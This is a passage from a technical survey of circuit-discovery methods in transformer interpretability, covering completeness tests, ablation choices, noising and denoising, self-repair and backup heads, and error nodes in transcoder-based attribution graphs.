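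Ablating the naive circuit in GPT-2 small would probably also fail to reveal that the circuit is incomplete. The ablation removes the heads that steer the name movers away from "John", so the backup name movers would no longer have a reliable signal about which name to copy.

The complement test misses the backup only because A is strictly necessary. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván analyse a nearly identical network in which A contributes half the score and either B or D contributes the other half. Ablating A and B in that network would leave D's contribution intact, so the complement score would be 0.5 instead of 0. The complement test can therefore detect a missing backup when the output reflects partial success, but not when one failed step reduces the score to 0.

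Removing components one at a time would have been enough to find D, and a circuit of 26 heads needs only 26 such removals. Adding all the pairs brings the total to 351. But if the circuit already contained both B and D, and the network had a third copier, E, finding E would require removing B and D together. Each further backup requires removing a larger subset, which is why the full definition covers all subsets.

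### When every circuit passes

A second weakness of the complement test appeared when *Query Circuits* used it to compare methods. That paper looks for the connections behind a network's answer to one particular question, where most earlier work averaged over many sentences of the same form. Scores for single questions are delicate. For one multiple-choice question about marketing, the network scored −0.04, a corrupted version of the question gave −0.16, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual normalised score is 2.15, because the formula divides by a difference of only 0.12. *Query Circuits* therefore uses a bounded measure, normalised deviation faithfulness:

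$$\text{NDF}(C)=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{F(M)-F(C)}{F(M)-F(M')}\right|,\,1\right)$$

where F(M′) is the network's result on the corrupted question. The measure is 1 if the circuit matches the network. It is 0 if the circuit misses, in either direction, by at least the whole effect of the corruption.

The paper's search method rewrites the question in nine ways, derives a circuit from the original and each rewrite, and keeps the circuit that is most faithful on the original question. On exam questions from MMLU, circuits with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. A standard method needed about 200,000 connections to do as well.

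Some evidence suggests that the best-scoring of ten circuits is not just lucky. For one sentence of the Mary-and-John type, seven circuits of 500 connections shared 66 connections. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one derived from the original wording, so using that wording alone would have missed them.

The search methods differed greatly in how faithful their circuits were, but the complement scores were low for all of them. *Query Circuits* explains that a low score for both a circuit and its complement only means that neither contains a combination of connections that can do the task on its own. A poor circuit can include enough important connections that removing them breaks the network, but not enough to do the task. The measure, NDF, may also hide differences between complements, because it is 0 both for a complement that behaves like the fully corrupted network and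 for one that strongly favours a wrong answer.

### Objections to the subset test

Niels and Iván also criticize the full definition because it includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty, so any unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete. They would prefer criteria that measure separate things, and they note that a bad score doesn't show how to improve the circuit. The overlap does little harm if researchers report the gap for the empty set alongside the others. Wang and colleagues' circuit has a gap of 0.46 when nothing is removed and 3.09 in the worst case found, so imperfect faithfulness can't explain most of its incompleteness.

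A stranger objection is that removing a component from a circuit can make it complete. Suppose that A does the task alone and two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit of A and the +1 component gives the wrong answer, so it fails the subset test, but A alone passes. Niels and Iván take this as a penalty for surplus parts, which is odd in a measure meant to detect missing ones. But adding the −1 component would also fix the circuit, so one could equally say that the −1 component was missing. The example also assumes that ablation sets values to zero. With mean ablation, a constant component keeps its value and the problem disappears, although a milder version returns if the two components vary a little.

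Niels and Iván's third point, which is harder to settle, is that the subset test requires a circuit to include every backup, even those that do almost nothing in the intact network. They call this a design decision that one can argue for or against. The backups are arguably irrelevant to someone who wants to know why the network output "Mary" on this occasion, but they are essential to someone who plans to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit.

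### What the ablation contributes to the score

Every test of this kind depends on how the experimenters ablate. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit while changing one detail at a time:

- Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the test also respected the circuit's token positions.
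- Replacing activations with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit, also lowered the scores.
- Using more sentences to compute the averages raised them.

The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 83%, while averaging the percentages for the two sentences gives 130%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit.

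The individual sentence scores behind the 87% average also vary widely. The middle half of them spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single sentences. The incompleteness score also compares averages, so a small gap could come from large errors that cancel between sentences.

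Some of these differences are mistakes that researchers can avoid, such as testing a set of connections by ablating whole heads. Others reflect a real choice about what to explain, and different ablations can then give different circuits that are both correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network, compiled by hand, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection doesn't belong in the circuit under that ablation. It does belong under zero ablation, because setting the value to zero removes the position information.

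Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the Mary-and-John circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who take that as given and ask only which name. Completeness then depends on the ablation as well as on the quantity of interest. Miller and colleagues tested faithfulness, not completeness, but the incompleteness and complement scores use the same ablations, so the choice almost certainly affects them too.

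### Statistical tests instead of a search

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes three strict tests that require neither a search over subsets nor a decision about how small a gap is small enough. The first, equivalence, checks whether the circuit and the network are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The second, independence, checks whether the complement's score on an input is statistically unrelated to the network's score. This is more demanding than requiring a complement score near 0, because a complement that does badly on average could still do slightly better on inputs where the network scores well. The third, minimality, checks the circuit for unnecessary connections.

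They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from networks compiled by hand, where the right circuit is known, and both passed everything. The other four came from trained networks:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
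| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The passes on the independence test are weaker evidence than the failures. A circuit passes if the test finds no significant relationship between the two scores, which can happen even when a relationship exists if the test is too weak to detect it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this occurs.

They also offer less strict tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Knocking out the Mary-and-John circuit did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size, drawn from either its complement or the whole network. The same was true of the other circuits from trained networks, except that knocking out the documentation circuit did no more damage than knocking out random circuits from the whole network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that all 75 of its circuits outranked 100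 random sets of connections of equal size. Beating random sets is a useful but low minimum standard, because a few connections chosen at random are unlikely to form a working route from the input to the answer.

An important group of components in a circuit can also look no better than random when researchers remove only a few of them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studies how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. About twenty attention heads copy the category of each example onto its label. Together, the top twenty carry between 64% and 92% of the effect, but none carries more than 5%. Knocking out six of them had no more effect than knocking out six random heads from the same layers.

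Shi and colleagues also found that ablating the Mary-and-John circuit took the output further from the network's normal behaviour than ablating the entire network did. This happened when they replaced activations with values from an altered sentence, but not when they set them to zero. Perhaps the components that remain after ablating the circuit push the output towards the wrong name, while ablating the whole network leaves both names equally likely. Shi and colleagues conclude that measuring the damage done by removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

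None of the three strict tests would detect the missing backup, D, in A AND (B OR D). The circuit of A and B matches the network on every input, so it passes equivalence. The complement lacks A and always outputs 0, which is unrelated to anything the network does, so the circuit passes independence. The circuit fails if it loses either A or B, so it also passes minimality. Finding D requires removing B while leaving A in place.

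## Why do circuits that reproduce the output miss parts that matter?

The missing backup D is an example of redundancy, the main reason a circuit can match a network's output and still be incomplete. The intact network and the circuit both work without D, so a search that scores components by how much damage removing them causes gives D a zero, and a search for the smallest faithful circuit leaves it out.

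### Removing information and restoring it

Researchers can test a component in two directions. In noising, they run the network on the ordinary ("clean") sentence but give the component the value it would have on an altered ("corrupted") sentence. This shows whether the behaviour depends on the component. In denoising, they run the network on the corrupted sentence and give the component its clean value, which shows whether the component can restore the behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits use noising.

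Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use AND and OR gates in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* to explain why each experiment can miss things. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to gates that add their inputs, which they call ADDER gates. Their toy model has two attention heads that each add 1 to a total x. The AND gate outputs ReLU(x − 1) and the OR gate outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − x). In the ADDER gate, one head adds 1.5 and the output is x.

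| Gate | Output with both heads | Noising one head | Output with neither head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | falls to 0 | 0 | stays at 0 |
| OR | 1 | stays at 1 | 0 | rises to 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | falls to 1 or 1.5 | 0 | rises to 1 or 1.5 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate but neither input of the OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, and both experiments find the inputs of the ADDER gate.

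In practice, the search procedure also affects how much of an OR gate goes missing. Chen and colleagues compare three kinds:

- EAP estimates every connection's effect from gradients. The formula for the OR gate is the one that Sundararajan and colleagues used to show that plain gradients can miss a real effect. Its slope is zero when both heads are on, so EAP misses both of them.
- ACDC removes connections one at a time and permanently discards those that make little difference. It discards the first head it tries, then finds that the other has become essential.
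- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep by trying to match the network with as few as possible. It also keeps one head, and its starting values determine which.

Two runs of ACDC or EdgePruning can therefore return different circuits for the same behaviour, both equally faithful.

### Running both experiments

The obvious remedy is to use noising and denoising together. Chen and colleagues did this for all three search methods on GPT-2 small. They tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections on three tasks, which were the Mary-and-John task, one about years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15") and one about agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves"). Ablating the combined circuits did more damage than ablating circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, which fits the prediction that EAP misses OR gates entirely.

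The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the Mary-and-John task, combining the experiments reduced the average count by about 510 with EdgePruning, 127 with ACDC and 15 with EAP.

Faithfulness hardly changed, except in EAP's circuits, where it improved. Chen and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better than existing ones, and describe their contribution as largely theoretical. But their theory predicts this result, since a circuit needs only one input of an OR gate to be faithful. A bigger weakness is that the evidence for completeness comes mostly from the complement test, which can fail to detect a missing backup.

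The combined method also classifies connections as inputs to AND gates if only noising finds them, to OR gates if only denoising does, and to ADDER gates if both do. In the Mary-and-John circuit, OR gates mostly had inputs from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly had inputs from different classes. This makes sense if heads of the same class can substitute for each other.

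The proportions of the gates are less convincing. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds of connection, while EdgePruning found mostly ADDER connections. Both methods searched the same network, GPT-2 small, so the proportions partly reflect the search method. The classification also depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will include ADDER connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will label them as AND.

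### Are three kinds of gate enough?

Chen and colleagues state without proof that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. The claim is false if every input to an ADDER gate has a positive effect. Switching on an input to any of the three gates then never lowers the output, so no combination of them can produce XOR, where switching on the second input turns the output off. Allowing inputs with negative effects solves this, but by the universal matching theorem a weighted sum of ANDs can then represent any function of components that are either on or off, so we learn little about networks from the claim.

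Even if the claim is true, the gates in the formula may not exist as separate components in the network. Suppose that a component switches on when at least two of its three inputs, A, B and C, are on. We can write this as (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C), but the network has no components for the three ANDs, so experimenters can only intervene on A, B and C. Noising one input leaves the other two on, which is enough to keep the output on. Denoising one input turns on only that one, which isn't enough to turn the output on. Both experiments therefore give all three inputs a score of zero.

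A greedy search would do better, but it would still drop the first input it tried. If that input is C, the circuit contains A and B, which are enough to make it faithful. It also passes the complement test, because C can't do the task alone. But if A is removed from both the circuit and the network, the network still works using B and C, while the circuit has only B and fails. So combining noising and denoising helps, but it can't guarantee a complete circuit.

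### Why the two experiments disagree in GPT-2

Real components are rarely simply on or off. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a more general account of the difference between noising and denoising. Write Y with two subscripts, the first for the component and the second for the rest of the network, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Then

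$$\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{01}}_{\text{noising}}=\underbrace{Y_{10}-Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising}}+\underbrace{\left(Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}\right)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The last term is a pairwise interaction like the one in the Möbius formula, but between the component and everything that bypasses it. In the OR gate, this interaction is −1, which cancels the denoising effect of 1. In the AND gate, it is 1, so noising reveals an effect that denoising does not.

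They measured these terms for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Restoring the strongest name mover to the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575. But the interaction was −2.281, so removing the same head from the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. This head ranks first by denoising but twelfth by noising, and four of the backup name movers fall from ranks 4–12 by denoising to ranks 15–128 by noising.

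The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. All of them rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only one does under denoising. These heads supply information that other heads use, so restoring one of them has little effect when the rest of the network is still processing a sentence without a repeated name.

The noising and denoising rankings disagree more when the two sentences differ more. When only one word changes between singular and plural, the rankings have a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary-and-John task with three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence, the correlation is 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Interactions were also absent from 99 of 129 small networks that the program Tracr had compiled from written instructions. Researchers often use such networks as benchmarks, but success on them is weak evidence that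 a method can handle interactions in a trained model.

### Self-repair

A trained model can also be redundant because some components change their behaviour when another is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it can't be explained entirely by dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause in GPT-2 small.

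Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, mainly in the later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair was larger than the direct effect, so ablating the head raised the logit.

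Some of the repair happened even when the ablated head was in the last layer and no other head or MLP could respond to the change. The cause is a normalization step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the normalization now amplifies the remainder by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair of direct effects to this step. No backup component produces this part of the repair, so a circuit can't include one to account for it.

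Another part comes from neurons that partly erase what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, so the head's net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, although it looks as if another component had compensated for the missing head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how self-repair works in general. They studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply ablating these neurons, they varied the strength λ of their signal, from 1 in the intact model through 0 for no signal to −1 for the value on the opposite statement. They then measured how much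 each later unit contributed to the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 units tested, 68 responded gradually as the signal weakened, whereas a true backup should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone and then switch on. Of these 68, 52 had a negative slope γ, meaning they helped more as the signal weakened. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads in the layers after the name movers also had reliably negative slopes. A negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the intact network, had by far the steepest of these slopes.

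There is good evidence that the response is gradual but weaker evidence that it is linear, because curves predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths considerably better than lines did. A negative slope also doesn't prove that a head was interfering in the intact network, where λ is 1. If the line passes through zero at that point, the head contributes nothing in the intact network and starts to help as soon as the signal weakens.

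### Looking for backups after a failure

If backups matter only when something else has failed, researchers can cause the failure first and then look for them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this idea into a score. The user supplies a set S of primary components. For every other component u, the method measures the effect of ablating u twice, once with S in place and once with S removed, and subtracts:

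$$\text{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u)$$

Here δz is the change in the logits when u is ablated, and ℰ is the squared size of that change, weighted by the probabilities the intact network gives to each token. A component equally important in both conditions scores zero, while a backup scores high because its effect grows.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network can fail to separate a backup from a component that does nothing. Their proof uses a network whose output is

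$$q+(1-q)\,b$$

where q is 1 if the primary components are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the activation of a backup. Another component, n, has no effect on the output. Both b and n have an activation of 1. With the primaries present, the formula gives 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b therefore changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, just as for n. Any score based on activations, gradients and single ablations must treat b and n alike. Once the primaries are gone, the output equals b, so ablating b destroys it, while ablating n still does nothing.

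This formula is the OR gate again, since q + (1 − q)b equals q + b − qb. The proof therefore doesn't rule out using denoising to distinguish b from n. If a corrupted input switches off both q and b, restoring b alone brings the output back, while restoring n does not. The proof also covers only a perfectly dormant backup, which may be rare in practice.

In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup name mover ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed each of 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the average AUC was only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads and not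 just on disturbing the network.

The 0.941 is slightly inflated because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that took over. A separate experiment provides better evidence that the method finds heads that compensate. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't compensate. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the documented backups were held and 0.27 when random heads were.

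They also added the eight heads to a circuit without backups and measured its incompleteness for only one removal, that of the name movers. The measure compares how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the network. For the table's second column of numbers, they removed the chosen heads along with the name movers. The column shows how far the resulting logit difference is from the one they got by removing the documented backups instead. The last column shows how much the removal disturbs the network's predictions on unrelated text.

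| Heads chosen | Incompleteness after adding them | Distance from removing the documented backups | Disturbance of unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | | |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Documented backups | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Largest effect after the removal | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.47 |

The cruder method in the last row measures only how much a head matters after the name movers are removed, not how much it mattered before. It got the lowest incompleteness score, but its heads behave less like the documented backups than random heads do. The score can therefore improve when a circuit gains strong heads, whether or not they are the missing ones. The heads found by conditional co-ablation don't behave much more like the documented backups than random heads do, either.

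Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with a direct measurement of how much each head repairs, in twelve tests covering four mechanisms. The two agreed better than chance in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement. In eight further models from six families, adding the heads the method selected always gave a more complete circuit than adding random heads. But in three of the eight, adding the model's next-strongest induction heads did as well or better.

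Conditional co-ablation also requires the user to supply the primary components, which works when a first search has found them. It doesn't help when two components hide each other completely, because a search by noising finds neither, so the user has nothing to remove first.

### Parts that push the wrong way

A circuit can also omit components because they make the network's answer worse, for example when researchers rank connections by signed score. In GPT-2 small, a denoising search for helpful components would leave out both negative name movers, because restoring one to a corrupted run lowers the logit difference by 0.8 and restoring the other lowers it by 1.6.

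How much harm these heads do depends on other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one S-inhibition head roughly halved the harm from both. After they ablated the name movers, one of the negative name movers began to help. A list that labels each head as helpful or harmful would be wrong about this head once the name movers failed.

Similar reversals occur outside the circuit. Ablating the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. This reversal probably explains why Shi and colleagues found that ablating the circuit took the network further from its normal behaviour than ablating everything.

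Other components influence an important part of the network but have little effect on its output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. A search for only the things survival depends on therefore misses the boulder and can't explain why the hiker ducked.

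Marks and colleagues' circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing to explain how the network computes that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Including every such influence would make the explanation enormous, so Mueller recommends keeping only some of them and using more varied inputs to filter out those that matter only for a few examples.

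### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours seem to have no backup circuit. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between living and non-living things. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for something like a light. The researchers found circuits that recovered at least 85% of this preference, then removed each circuit from its model and searched the rest for another. They also searched after removing only the most important connections. They found no strong backup in either case.

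This is evidence against assuming that language models duplicate everything, but it doesn't rule out backups that share an early step with the main circuit. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections nearly eliminated the behaviour in every model, and one of the highest-ranked carries the input into the first MLP. If every route needs that connection, removing it disables the backups too, just as removing A hides D in A AND (B OR D). Three of the four circuits also contained 7% to 13% of the model's connections, so they may already have included some backups. Punzo and colleagues say that the circuits should not be read as complete or unique.

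### Should an explanation include a part that never acts?

No experiment can settle whether an explanation of what a network does has to include backups, parts that would act only if something else failed.

Mueller connects this problem to an old puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit it together and either alone would have shattered it, neither throw was necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, Billy's is a backup that wasn't needed. This is called preemption. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermining causes as ones that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

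An overdetermining component, such as either of two identical routes, is part of how the model produced the output, so leaving it out is a mistake on any view. The disagreement is only about preempted components, such as a head that copies "Mary" only after the name movers are removed.

There is a good case for leaving these out. Billy's rock doesn't explain why the bottle broke, and a dormant backup doesn't explain why the network preferred "Mary". Once we include parts that would have acted, it is also hard to know where to stop, because each backup may have its own backup that acts only if the first one fails too. And ablation can put a network into states it never reaches in ordinary use, so some of what we find may be irrelevant to its normal behaviour.

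Backup components can matter even to people who don't plan to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit, because an unusual input might leave the main components inactive and activate the backups. Mueller adds that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a method that misses redundant parts will systematically miss those kinds of information, which is worse than missing a few components at random.

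Which patterns an explanation must capture depends on its purpose. Even one meant to predict the effects of removing parts only has to cover the removals its users care about.

The choice may also matter less in practice than the philosophical examples suggest, because few of the known backups are inactive. In GPT-2 small, the eight backup name movers together add 0.57 to the logit difference through their direct effects while the name movers are working, and 1.68 after the name movers are removed. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect with or without the name movers. An explanation of what happened should include these backups, because they make a smaller contribution at the same time as the name movers, whereas Billy's rock arrives too late to contribute.

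## How much computation is left in the error terms of feature graphs?

A circuit built from attention heads omits only the parts researchers choose to leave out, but one built from learned features also omits whatever the features fail to reproduce, even if it includes every feature. Marks and colleagues therefore included error nodes in their feature circuits to hold the difference between the network's real activations and those reconstructed from features.

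### From a prompt to a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a way of building feature graphs that several later teams adopted. They tried it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024.

The method relies on transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP's output from its input by way of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Once the transcoder is ready, building a graph takes four steps:

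1. Run the network on one prompt. Record the attention patterns (how much each head reads from each position), the divisors in the normalization steps and the outputs of the MLPs.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the divisors at these values.
3. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is the recorded output minus the prediction.
4. Draw a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely next token, and connect them with edges.

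Step 3 amounts to writing the output of the MLP in layer ℓ as

$$y^\ell=\underbrace{\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^k}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon^\ell}_{\text{error}}$$

where aᵏ holds the activations of the features that read from layer k, and the matrix W turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Because of the freezing in step 2, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. An edge's weight is the source's activation times a constant, and the edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold.

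The rebuilt network gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. That is no evidence of good features, since a transcoder that always predicted zero would also produce an exact match, with the entire output of every MLP in the error terms. Without the error terms the match is much looser. Using the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the rebuilt network and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.)

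Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one.

### Two scores on six nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the output comes from error nodes. Suppose a network completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A very small graph of this computation, with invented weights, might contain the token "Dallas", a feature for Dallas, a feature for Texas, a feature that promotes the word "Austin", an error node and the output.

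| Node | Incoming edges | Share from the error node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 8 from the Austin feature, 2 from the error node | 0.2 | 1 |
| Austin feature | 4 from the Texas feature, −1 from the error node | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Texas feature | 4 from the Dallas feature, 1 from the error node | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Dallas feature | 3 from the token | 0 | 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512 |

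The shares come from dividing the absolute value of each weight by the total for that node, so a negative edge counts as much as a positive one. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If P is the matrix of shares, the total path strengths between all pairs of nodes are

$$B=P+P^2+P^3+\cdots=(I-P)^{-1}-I$$

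Write r for a node's influence on the output, counting the output's own influence as 1, and e for the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Then

$$\text{replacement}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tokens}} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_t r_t\,(1-e_t)}{\sum_t r_t}$$

where the sums for completeness run over the features and the output. In the example, the only path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the replacement score is 0.51. The completeness score is (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.512) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = 0.83.

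To see why the two differ so much, imagine walking backwards from the output and choosing an incoming edge at random at each node, in proportion to its share. The replacement score is the chance that the walk ends at a token. The completeness score is the fraction of steps that don't lead to an error node. Each walk takes at most one step to an error node, because it ends there, so

$$\text{completeness}=1-\frac{1-\text{replacement}}{L}$$

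where L is the average number of steps, about 2.95 in the example. For a given replacement score, longer chains therefore have a higher completeness score.

Researchers count the nodes they prune from a graph as errors. If we prune the Texas feature, the replacement score falls to 0 because every path from the token passes through it. The completeness score is still 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44, although the graph no longer connects Dallas to Austin.

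### Scores of real graphs

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built a graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. Their program sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", and the scores cover only those 458 features. They also report scores for a version for which a person picked 21 features. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give approximate scores for transcoders they trained on two small language models.

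| Source | Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Sentence about patent examiners, cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Same sentence, separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Birardi and Paulo | Dallas prompt, 458 features grouped by a program | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Birardi and Paulo | Dallas prompt, 21 features picked by a person | 0.70 | 0.30 |
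| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The rows come from different models and prompts, and some graphs had more removed than others, so the last row doesn't show that feature graphs have improved since 2025. The first two rows are easier to compare. Separate transcoders produce longer chains, with an average path length of 3.7 against 2.3, measured on another prompt. These have more places where influence can enter from an error node, which lowers the replacement score but hardly changes the completeness score.

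Pruning lowers the scores gradually. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning settings left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and stricter settings left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The simplified diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* contain less than these graphs. The paper deliberately doesn't score them, because they leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

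A lower score doesn't always make a graph less useful. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the network answer "Austin" on prompts about 49 other states by suppressing features of the original state and amplifying features of Texas. This worked for 40 states when they used the Texas features their program had grouped, and for 38 when they used the ones the person had picked. Swapping in random features never worked.

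Features that carry a small share of the influence can still matter to the behavior being explained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. In Qwen-3 14B, features for the planned word carried only a small proportion of the total influence, probably because most of it went towards producing some article, whether "a" or "an". But ablating these features made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. If a transcoder missed such features, the graph could have a high score and still not explain the choice of article.

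Scores can also be much worse on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled capitals and letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure matters because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text.

### Running out of time

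Some of the influence in an error node may come from features the transcoder did find. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and finding the inputs to each one takes a separate computation. The *circuit-tracer* software (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets users limit how many nodes it traces.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explicitly accounts for the untraced features in its feature graphs of FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. Each graph explains the activation of one feature. The search starts from that feature and repeatedly traces the inputs of whichever nodes seem most influential, until it has traced 1,000 nodes, which takes about 40 minutes on a fast processor. By then it has also found many features whose effect on the graph is known but whose inputs have not been traced. The method moves the contributions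 of these features into truncation-error nodes, which are separate from the nodes for the transcoder's errors.

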